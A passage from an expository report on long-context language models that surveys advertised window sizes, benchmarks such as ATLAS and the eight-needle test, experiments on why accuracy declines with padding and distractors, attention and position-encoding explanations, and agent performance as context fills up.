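| August 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 million, as a trial |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 1 million |
| May 2026 | Subquadratic, SubQ | 12 million |
| July 2026 | Refiant, Protea | 10 million |
| November 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 1 million |
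| December 2026 | Subquadratic, SubQ Savant | 4 million |

Anthropic adopted million-token windows later than its rivals. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, quotes Anthropic's engineers arguing in September 2025 that irrelevant text would be a problem for windows of every size, and that managing the context better mattered more than enlarging it. Six months later the company made the million-token window generally available, as it announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. OpenAI went from a million tokens in GPT-4.1 to 256,000 in GPT-5.2, then back to a million in GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT-5.4* presents the larger window as a way for agents to plan and check long tasks.

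Using the full advertised million-token window may also cost extra. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000, while Anthropic had dropped its surcharge.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) lists ten million tokens as Llama 4's advertised length. Digital Applied's *AI Context Window Comparison 2026* (2026) gives that figure for the Scout version, but adds that its recall drops significantly beyond a million tokens in independent tests. The larger claims of 2026 come from start-ups. Subquadratic claimed that its 12-million-token model found a planted sentence 92.1% of the time at full length, but nobody outside the company had confirmed this, according to Codersera's *SubQ* (2026). Refiant claims that its 10-million-token model, Protea, can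 take in a company's entire codebase at once (SiliconANGLE, *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed at about a million tokens.

### Why finding one sentence proved little

Developers could advertise such lengths with some confidence because their models passed the first popular test, needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester fills the window with essays, inserts one unrelated sentence at a chosen depth, and asks a question that only that sentence answers. Repeating this at many lengths and depths shows where the model stops finding the sentence. By 2024, almost every model compared in *HELMET* had a close to perfect score at 128,000 tokens.

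The sentence stands out from its surroundings, like the frame of text that Google planted in hours of footage. It also usually shares words with the question, so a model can succeed by matching those words without understanding the rest of the file.

Two later benchmarks corrected this impression. RULER (2024) expanded the test to 13 tasks, adding harder retrieval, counting and reasoning. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that RULER found most models' effective length rarely exceeded half the claimed length. NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the sentence that answers it, so a question about who has been to Paris might depend on a sentence about someone who lives near the Louvre. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models it tested scored less than half as high as on short inputs.

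Other tests plant several needles that look alike. In MRCR, a benchmark from OpenAI, a long conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about rain, each with a different poem in reply, and the model has to reproduce the sixth. This requires the model to find the poems and keep track of their order. A model that found all eight and chose one at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4% on this version at a million tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. The survey also mentions a claim that the model recalls 99.7% of planted information at that length. The claim could not be traced to Google's technical report, and the survey suggests that it comes from an easier test.

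### What ATLAS measures

Huang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan and Fudan University, adapted existing tests to a common set of lengths. They treat the first three abilities in the table as basic operations and the rest as applications.

| Ability | Task | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Pick the right one of eight look-alike passages (MRCR) | 792 |
| Aggregation | Find and combine facts scattered through the text | 800 |
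| Reasoning | Follow the links in a network given as a list of connections (GraphWalks) | 800 |
| Question answering | Identify the passages that bear on a question among many that do not | 800 |
| In-context learning | Classify a new case from labeled examples in the input | 800 |
| Code | Answer questions about a code repository and fix faults in it | 1,043 |
| Memory | Recall details from a long conversation | 800 |
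| Holistic assessment | Answer difficult questions about real documents | 603 |

ATLAS has 6,438 items. Each of the first seven abilities has separate items at each length, doubling from 8,000 tokens up to a million. Code starts at 32,000 tokens because a real repository doesn't fit into less. The holistic questions use documents at their original lengths, since shortening or padding them would change the task.

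The score for an ability is the area under the curve of accuracy against length. For each pair of neighboring lengths, the formula averages the two scores and weights the result by the number of tokens between them:

area score = Σ (next length − length) × (score + next score)/2 ÷ (longest − shortest)

Suppose a model scores 90 at every length up to 128,000 tokens, then 60 at 256,000, 50 at 512,000 and 40 at a million. Its area score is 90 up to 128,000 tokens and about 57 up to a million. The interval from 512,000 to a million tokens carries half the weight in the second score because it is half the total range.

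Huang and colleagues then average the scores for the three basic abilities into one number and those for the four applications they test by length into another. They combine these two numbers with the holistic score through a harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of the three reciprocals. A low value pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. Kimi-Linear-48B, for example, scores 63.5, 47.8 and 29.4 up to 128,000 tokens, which gives a harmonic mean of 42.4 and an ordinary average of 46.9. Using a harmonic mean instead of an ordinary average hardly affects the ranking of the 26 models.

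### The leaders at 128,000 and at a million tokens

The table shows nine of the 26 models. The last two columns give relative falls in score, as percentages, when the range extends to a million tokens. The last column covers only the three basic abilities.

| Model | Overall, up to 128,000 | Overall, up to 1 million | Fall | Fall in basic abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% | 23% |
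| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 14% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 63.1 | 12% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 26% | 33% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60% | 61% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads at 128,000 tokens by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score. Claude Opus 4.6 leads at a million tokens by two points, barely more than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 does best on the basic abilities at both lengths but does less well on the applications.

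The overall scores understate the loss on very long inputs because the holistic score is the same in both columns and the figure for a million tokens includes the results at shorter lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro's area score for retrieval falls from 85.0 to 49.7, which implies an average of about 45 between 128,000 tokens and a million.

For some models, however, the fall mostly reflects a short window. When an input was too long for a model, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a window of 200,000 tokens, drops from 66.4 at 128,000 to 54.4 at 256,000, the first tested length that exceeds its window. GPT-5.2 falls from fourth place to eighth partly for the same reason. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sudden drops beyond 128,000 tokens reflect both real weakness and inputs that do not fit. The average fall of 24% across the 26 models therefore overstates how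 much performance declines within a model's window. The models in the table that advertise a million tokens fall by about 8% to 17%.

Scores for retrieval and question answering decline most. GPT-5.2's area score for question answering drops from 74.9 to 30.5, but it scores 98 on in-context learning over the full range. Its in-context learning score probably stays high because the examples left after the cutting are enough to classify a new case. Code scores decline little for nearly all models, perhaps because a question about a program often depends on one part of it.

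Good results on one ability don't reliably predict good results on another. Qwen3.6-Plus ranks first on retrieval up to 128,000 tokens but 22nd on code. Kimi-K2.6 ranks 18th on the basic abilities and 6th on the applications. A company choosing a coding assistant by its retrieval score could easily pick the wrong model.

Models that reason before they answer lost less of their overall score. Eleven of the 15 lost less than 25%, while the models that don't reason first lost about 20% to 60%. Huang and colleagues present this as a correlation, since reasoning models also differ in their training data and methods.

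ATLAS has about 100 items per ability at each length, so each such score, if near 50, is uncertain by about ten points either way. It covers only English, leaves out summaries because no reliable automatic score exists for them, and tests memory with conversations written by models. It doesn't test agents, whose context grows as they work. It is also expensive to run, using about 1.7 billion tokens per model, nearly half of them in million-token inputs. Testing only at 128,000 tokens costs about a seventh as much and produces almost the same ranking, but it misses any drop in scores at longer lengths.

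### Working out an effective length

An effective length requires a curve of scores, a task and a standard. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the eight-needle test, which *Long Context Benchmarks* collects, provide the curve:

| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 95.3% | 97.2% |
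| 32,000 to 64,000 | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | beyond its window | 57.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | beyond its window | 36.6% |

To find GPT-5.4's effective length, go down the column until the score falls below the standard, and take the top of the last band that met it:

| Standard | Effective length | Share of the advertised million |
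|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64,000 | 6% |
| 80% | 128,000 | 13% |
| 75% | 256,000 | 26% |
| 50% | 512,000 | 51% |

The effective length varies eightfold with the standard. Because the bands are wide, a small difference in score can also change it a lot. GPT-5.4 misses the 80% standard in the sixth band by 0.7 points, and a 79% standard would double its effective length.

GPT-5.2's score at about 256,000 tokens is 77.0%, 70.0% or 63.9%, depending on the source, because testers used different reasoning settings and averaging methods. Only the first score meets a 75% standard.

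By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same effective length at 75%, and they score within 2.3 points of each other at every length both accept. That effective length is all of GPT-5.2's window but only about a quarter of GPT-5.4's. A model's effective length can therefore be a low share of its advertised length just because the developer offers a longer window, so a buyer should compare effective lengths in tokens.

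Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% on the eight-needle test at a million tokens in Anthropic's own evaluation, so its whole window is usable if the standard is 75%. If the standard is 80%, the longest published length at which it passes is 256,000 tokens, where it scored 93.0%.

A model's effective length depends on the task as much as on the standard. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of connections between points. At a million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 71.1% when asked which points link to a given point, but only about 40% when asked for all the points a certain number of steps away. With a standard of 50%, its effective length is a million tokens on the needles and the first graph task, but shorter on the second.

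Digital Applied puts effective capacity at 60 to 70% of the advertised figure, and the survey repeats a similar rule. For GPT-5.4, that is 600,000 to 700,000 tokens. The model scored 36.6% on the eight-needle test in the band that includes that range, so the rule would suit only users who can accept wrong answers almost two times out of three.

### Questions of equal length and unequal difficulty

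In October 2026 Qin, Barker and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, examined what else besides length makes a question hard. They collected 6,550 questions about real texts from 17 existing benchmarks, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and marked the passages that each answer depends on. From these they calculated three quantities:

- Scope is the share of the input that the evidence takes up.
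- Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and the last piece of evidence.
- Depth is the number of steps that must follow one another to reach the answer.

If a 100,000-token file contains two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, starting at tokens 20,000 and 60,000, the scope is 1%. Of the 99,000 irrelevant tokens, 39,500 lie between the passages, so the dispersion is 0.40. A question about which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because the model can look up both dates independently and then has to compare them. A question about a single planted sentence has almost no scope, no dispersion and a depth of one, which makes it about the easiest possible question for a file of any length.

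The study ran four models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and estimated how much each quantity mattered with the others held fixed. It compared a question at the 25th percentile of its benchmark with one at the 75th:

| Quantity | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scope | −2.1 |
| Length | −1.7 |
| Depth | −1.6 |
| Dispersion | −1.1 |

Length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was scattered, compared with 1.1 points when it was not. Qin and colleagues call this a sharp decline, which is a strong term for a difference of about one point. Still, the effects add up. Scores were 5.4 points below average on 164 questions that were above the median on all three properties but not extreme on any.

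The effects are much smaller than the losses in ATLAS, partly because questions within one benchmark often have similar lengths and none exceeds 256,000 tokens. Some measurements are also rough. Two models that labeled the depth of each question agreed in only 66% of cases, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash a wider scope went with slightly higher scores. The study is observational, so controlled experiments are a better guide to why accuracy falls.

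ATLAS suggests that users can sometimes make up for a long input by asking a narrower question. A model is much less likely to make a mistake when asked to find one clause in a 200,000-token contract than when asked to reconcile all the payment terms.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap for million-token windows has narrowed a lot since 2025, at least on tests with short answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% on the eight-needle test at that length. Sonnet 4.6, released five months later, scored 65.8%, and the larger Opus 4.6 scored 76%, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* also reports. Anthropic later put Opus 4.6 at 78.3%.

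Google's models improved first at moderate lengths. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the eight-needle score rose from 77.0% to 84.9% at 128,000 tokens but stayed at 26.3% at a million. Google's newer results are far better, though on a different test. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives Google's own figure of 95.2% for GraphWalks at 256,000 to a million tokens. AnotherWrapper's *Graphwalks BFS (256K-1M)*, a table of published scores for the harder graph task, gives 84.2% for Gemini 4 Argon and 77.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table is only a rough guide, because it also lists a hard-to-believe 100% for the older GPT-5.4. But even 77% would be nearly double what Opus 4.6 scored on this kind of task at a million tokens in February.

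These gains don't show that a model can use a million tokens for every task. Points and links in a graph have exact names, and a model that has learned the procedure can apply it to a longer list. Questions about contracts or medical records also require judging which passages are relevant and what they mean. ATLAS results for late-2026 models would be a good comparison, with separate scores for question answering and memory, where the spring models were much weaker.

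Most of the evidence beyond a million tokens comes from the companies that sell the models. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that Savant scored 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens, where no other model in its comparison has a score. The result would be remarkable if outsiders confirmed it, but RULER dates from 2024, and Huang and colleagues replaced its aggregation tasks because leading models made almost no mistakes on them. Savant scored 84.5% on questions that require combining several documents, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 84.2%.

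## Experiments on why long inputs lower accuracy

ATLAS measures how much accuracy models lose on long inputs but does not explain the loss. A longer input has more tokens, but it usually also has more text that resembles the answer, and it may put the relevant passage farther from the question. Two papers tried to separate these causes. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that models lose accuracy as the input grows even when they can find everything they need. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that extra text barely lowers accuracy in a simple lookup unless it competes with the answer. These results are more compatible than the titles suggest, because the first paper mainly tested solving problems and the second mainly tested finding a fact. Better training can apparently reduce much of the loss,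 though nobody has shown that training can eliminate it.

### Padding problems that models can already solve

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that cutting a long input to see whether the score improves can remove relevant text along with irrelevant text. Du and colleagues instead lengthened short problems. They put all the evidence needed for the answer at the start of each input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of padding in between. The problems were sums of three out of 50 listed variables, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

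In separate runs, the models had to copy out the evidence and the question, and any difference counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing would give 25%.

Du and colleagues padded inputs first with essays by the investor Paul Graham, then with whitespace. In a third test they hid the padding from the attention mechanism but still counted its positions, so the model saw only the evidence and the question, numbered as if thousands of tokens lay between them. The table shows how many points two small open models lost with 30,000 tokens of padding.

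| Model and task | Score without padding | Essays | Whitespace | Hidden padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 |
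| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 |

The paper's abstract mentions five models and gives the loss as 13.9% to 85%. Those figures are percentage points from the essay test, which included only the two models in the table. Llama's loss on GSM8K was less than 13.9 points.

Du and colleagues tested the other three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, only with visible whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 0 to 7 points, depending on the task. Gemini lost at most 3.9 points and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU and about 5 or 6 on the other tasks, but its results are doubtful because the paper prints identical figures for variable sums and programming. Du and colleagues ran every experiment only once.

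The copying test is weaker evidence than "perfect retrieval" suggests. A model that can reproduce the evidence when told to doesn't necessarily use it when answering. On MMLU, the model had to name an option without first writing out any reasoning. Copying also got worse in some cases at 30,000 tokens, including a 28.9-point drop for Mistral on MMLU.

To check whether distance was the problem, Du and colleagues moved all the whitespace to the front, so the evidence stayed next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

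### Changing the text around the answer

Hong and colleagues at Chroma ran a broader set of tests on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In most of the tests, they planted a sentence in a long text and changed one thing at a time. Chroma's retrieval business benefits if long inputs work badly, but the company published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

| What varied | Result |
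|---|---|
| How closely the planted sentence resembled the question | Accuracy fell faster with length when the resemblance was weaker |
| Number of distractors: none, one or four | One lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, more so in longer texts |
| Whether the sentence matched the topic of the text | In essays, off-topic sentences were easier to find; in research papers it hardly mattered |
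| Order of the surrounding sentences | Models did better when the sentences were shuffled |

The distractors resembled the answer. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. The Claude models often answered that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. With short inputs, the better models found even answer sentences that barely resembled the question, so the questions themselves were not too hard for them.

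The shuffling result surprised Hong and colleagues, who had expected a planted sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay than in a shuffled one. They do not explain this result or why accuracy falls as inputs get longer.

Every model tested did much better on extracts of about 300 tokens, containing only the relevant parts of a chat history, than on the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Reasoning before answering helped with both, but a gap remained. In another test, the models had to copy a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. Accuracy fell as the sequence grew, although there was almost nothing to search for. Input length alone may not explain the drop, because the answer grew along with the input, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

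### Same length, different content

Liu kept the length and the position of the evidence constant and changed only the surrounding text. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on inputs of 512 tokens and up, with the longest reaching about 32,000. The filler took one of three forms:

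- Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- Competing filler was more sentences about secret codes, with the noun drawn at random from a list of 51.
- Hidden filler was neutral text that the attention mechanism could not see, as in Du's third test.

Neutral filler had almost no effect. Four of the five models stayed at 97% accuracy or above up to 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or above up to 32,000. With competing filler, Qwen's accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu also compared the probability each model gave to the correct code with and without filler. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen's median probability fell by less than 1% with neutral numbers and about 117-fold with competing sentences.

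However, some competing sentences gave a different code for the same noun. An input of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of these on average, and nothing in the text showed which code Liu counted as correct. Even a perfect reader could only have split its probability evenly among about 51 codes, for a loss of 3.9 in natural logarithms, the unit of log-perplexity. Qwen's loss was 4.8, so most of it came from ambiguity in the text. With a single such sentence in 2,048 tokens, a perfect reader's loss would be 0.7, and Qwen's was 1.4. Qwen therefore did worse than it had to, but by less than its raw losses suggest.

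Sentences about the codes of other nouns barely affected accuracy in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Liu could not measure their effect in longer inputs, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one such sentence.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) provide better evidence about distraction in *The First Drop of Ink*, because each of their questions had one right answer. They placed a passage with the answer among others in an input of fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the share of hard distractors. These were Wikipedia passages related to the question, screened to exclude any that contained the answer. Much of the drop in accuracy came from raising that share from zero to 10%, which caused 58% of the total drop for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions.

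### Whether the findings conflict

Liu repeated Du's hidden-padding test on MMLU with two other models and also found losses, of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, but the two papers interpret the result differently. Du and colleagues treat hidden padding as a way to add length without distraction. Liu's lookup test suggests that hiding the padding is itself harmful, since Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points at 32,000 tokens when the filler was hidden and almost none when the same filler was visible. A model never sees the gaps that hidden padding leaves during its training. Du's own figures support this reading for Llama, which did worse with hidden padding than with visible whitespace on all four tasks.

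Whitespace is also a flawed control. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as much whitespace. Long runs of whitespace are probably rare enough in training data to disrupt a small model. This weakens Du's result with the whitespace at the front, even though hidden gaps can't explain that result.

The evidence for Liu's claim that length does little harm is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It comes mainly from random numbers, random words and a repeated sentence, not ordinary documents. Du's essays, which were also unrelated to the question, lowered accuracy far more, and Hong and colleagues found that coherent text is harder for models than shuffled text. Gao and colleagues came closest to testing how ordinary unrelated text affects accuracy. They started with about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors and 105,000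 tokens of random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose as they removed random passages and kept all the hard distractors. Removing hard distractors instead raised accuracy no more than this until almost none were left.

Liu acknowledges that length could still matter for reasoning. The evidence fits that view, since looking up a code takes one step, while summing three variables requires finding three values and then adding them. Testing models on problems that follow at least 30,000 tokens of ordinary, unrelated prose, with the evidence next to the question, would settle more of the dispute. None of these studies ran that test on current models. For now, competing text is the best-supported cause of lookup errors, and length itself plausibly reduces accuracy in reasoning by a smaller amount.

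### How attention can lose the answer

Attention weights add up to one, so extra tokens reduce the share that the relevant token gets. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of the others. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score, so the relevant token gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight as any other. Among 1,000 tokens it gets 96% of the attention, among 32,000 it gets 41%, and among a million it gets only 2%.

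*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a token keeps a fixed share of attention only if its lead in score over the other tokens grows with the logarithm of their number. To get half the attention, it needs a lead of about 6.9 among 1,000 tokens and 13.8 among a million. Liu's neutral filler tests this dilution directly, and up to 32,000 tokens it barely lowered Qwen's accuracy, so the model's lead was evidently large enough. Dilution may matter more at a million tokens, which these experiments did not reach.

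Distractors lower accuracy as much as unrelated text does, with far fewer tokens. A passage that resembles the question gets a high score, which the exponential in the softmax magnifies. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with scores of 9 for the right passage, about 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for an unrelated passage. With 100 unrelated passages, the right one gets 97% of the attention. If 10 of them are replaced by hard distractors, it gets 21%, and if all 100 are, it gets 3%. The first few distractors cause most of the drop, as they do in the accuracy figures.

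Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B support this account. In the small share of attention heads that find relevant text, the right passage scored 7 to 10 points above easy distractors but only 2 to 3 points above hard ones. Hard distractors scored 5.83 points higher than easy ones on average, so a token from a hard distractor draws about 340 times as much attention as one from easy filler. Liu measured attention in more than 126,000 trials and found that the attention left on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, compared with 2 to 8% for length. But within inputs that had no competing passages, it explained only 2 to 10%. Liu did not change the attention directly, so these results show that attention predicts failure but do not prove that it causes failure.

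### Position codes and rare examples

A network also has to represent each token's position. Many models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which treats each query and key as a list of pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. As a result, the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Each pair rotates at a different speed. With settings like those of Llama 3, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 full turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

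Fast pairs let the network tell a token from its neighbor, but at long distances their contribution to the score is close to random noise. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that this noise can reverse a preference. For example, a query about a country may favor "France" over "chair" at one distance and "chair" over "France" at another. Weakening the fast pairs makes preferences more stable, but then the network has trouble telling neighboring positions apart. In 49 test settings, reasoning tasks suffered mostly from reversed preferences and lookups mostly from blurred positions. This is another reason to expect lookup and reasoning results to differ.

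Hong and colleagues rescaled the rotations to stretch the window of their Qwen models from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, so those models' accuracy losses may partly reflect the stretching. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) reports that with badly chosen settings, a model can keep a low perplexity on long text while losing the ability to retrieve from it, so developers who check only perplexity could miss the problem. The accuracy losses with hidden padding are the clearest experimental sign that positions matter by themselves, since the model sees the same words and only their position numbers change. But these losses come from unfamiliar gaps in the numbering within the models' windows, and do not test positions beyond the training length.

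The remaining explanation is that models get too little training on connecting distant tokens. Even if every training text filled the window, only a quarter of the pairs of tokens would be more than half a window apart, and many texts are much shorter. Mohsin and colleagues cite a large collection of web text in which, with a window of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20% of the pairs were that far apart. Training adjusts the network less for distances that are rare in the data, so the network learns mainly to use nearby text. Du and colleagues suspect that a similar bias toward familiar positions explains their results. None of the experiments here changed the training text and measured the effect, so the support is indirect. Commercial models, for instance, mostly lost less accuracy than the small open ones on Du's problems, but they differ in many ways besides their training text.

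### A fixed limit or a matter of training

Mohsin and colleagues call the gap between advertised and effective length a "mathematical necessity". Their proof shows that any fixed lead in one token's attention score eventually fails as the input grows, but not that the lead has to stay fixed. A model that learned to increase the lead from 10.4 to 13.8, about a third, could keep half its attention on one token at a million tokens as well as at 32,000. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) adds that sharpening attention also makes a model more sensitive to noise and more likely to commit to the wrong passage. When Gao and colleagues sharpened attention after training, accuracy fell at every share of distractors. They suggest that the model would have to be trained with the sharper setting from the start.

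Wu and colleagues prove a stricter limit for RoPE. Under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison of scores cannot both stay stable and distinguish neighboring positions. But the proof covers one comparison in one attention head, and a model has many heads that could specialize. Wu and colleagues also raised accuracy by up to 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B by rescaling the fast pairs, without further training. These gains show that the models had not reached the limit on those tasks. The researchers think overcoming the limit completely would take a different design.

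The recent progress of commercial models supports the same conclusion. Claude's score on the eight-needle test at a million tokens more than tripled in five months, as the ATLAS section describes. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from training and how much from changes to the architecture, but the earlier score was not the limit for models of this general kind. Each design may have some fixed limit, but there is no good evidence that today's windows have reached it. However, when a text contains two contradictory codes with equal support, no amount of training lets a model tell which is right.

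### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model first copies the relevant passages from the long input. Software then puts only those passages and the question into a new prompt, which the model answers. The new prompt matters because copying the passages within the same window would leave all the padding in place. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K problems padded with essays.

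| Padding in tokens | Answering directly | Reciting, then answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

At the longest length, reciting raised accuracy by 31.2 points. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points without padding, so part of the gain is unrelated to length. Reciting cut the loss caused by padding from about 35 points to about 10.

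The gain was much smaller for a stronger model on a harder search. When GPT-4o answered questions about document collections from the RULER benchmark, reciting raised its accuracy by at most 4 points. On the harder of the two sets, accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 63.2% to 65.4%, and on the easier set it didn't change at that length.

The method works only if the model can pick out the right passages. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the small open models because failed retrieval made the method worse than answering directly. Gao's experiments suggest that when a model copies a few hard distractors along with the evidence, much of the problem remains in the shorter prompt. Reciting therefore works best on questions whose evidence is easy to recognize. If the model must solve part of the problem to know which passages matter, it may leave out something it needs.

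## Software and search agents whose context fills up

The experiments on long inputs gave a model one fixed text and one question. An agent builds up its own long text as it works, because every file it opens, every result a tool returns and every step of its reasoning goes into its context window, so even a two-line request can fill the window. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave seven models tasks with 8,000 tokens of information, and the models completed 64 to 96% of them. When the same requests involved 256,000 tokens, the models completed 3 to 21%. Software that summarizes old text or keeps notes recovers part of the loss. The length of the software tasks that agents can complete has kept doubling every few months despite unreliable long windows. It is much less certain that the same workarounds will be enough for work that takes weeks.

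### How a short request fills the window

An agent's parameters don't change while it works. Unless the software saves something elsewhere, the context window is its only memory of the job.

Vaughan, who writes a blog about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, estimates that a medium-sized project of 200 files with 300 lines each comes to about 600,000 tokens, or ten per line. An agent that read all of it would use more than half of a million-token window before changing anything. Search agents fill their windows with messages, tables and web pages. *Building an internal agent*, a developer's notes on the problem, reports that even GPT-4.1's window of 1,047,576 tokens can run out when an agent makes many tool calls or works with large files, although most of a company's internal agents never reach that limit.

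ATLAS found that accuracy falls well before the context window is full, and agents have the same problem. Vaughan thinks an agent's work stays good until the window is nearly full and then suffers all at once when the software has to compact it, which is too optimistic about the time before compaction.

### The same requests with more to read

Zeng and colleagues took 15 office and data tasks from an existing benchmark and varied how much information an agent needs to read for each one. In one task, the agent has to read course announcements and emails and list all the final exams in a spreadsheet. A program can add courses, messages, and complications such as a course without an exam, without changing the request. Scripts measure a task's size by fetching everything an agent would need to read and counting the tokens. Each task has five random versions at each of seven sizes, which makes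 75 runs per size. Another program checks the final result, and a run counts as a success only if everything is right.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed at five of the seven sizes.

| Model | Window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
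| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Claude did best up to 96,000 tokens and GPT-5.2 did best beyond that, but at 256,000 tokens GPT-5.2 succeeded 16 times and Claude 11, a difference that could be chance. The paper's average for Claude, 68.1, leaves out the largest size. Including it lowers the average to 60.5, still the highest of the seven models.

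Gemini 3 Flash's results are the clearest evidence that agents fail long before their windows are full. At 128,000 tokens, its runs used about 101,000 tokens on average, a tenth of its window, yet its success rate was a third of what it had been at 8,000. Claude's and DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret because their runs averaged 433,000 and 191,000 tokens, more than their windows hold. The software therefore dropped the oldest text, and the agents had to fetch some of it again.

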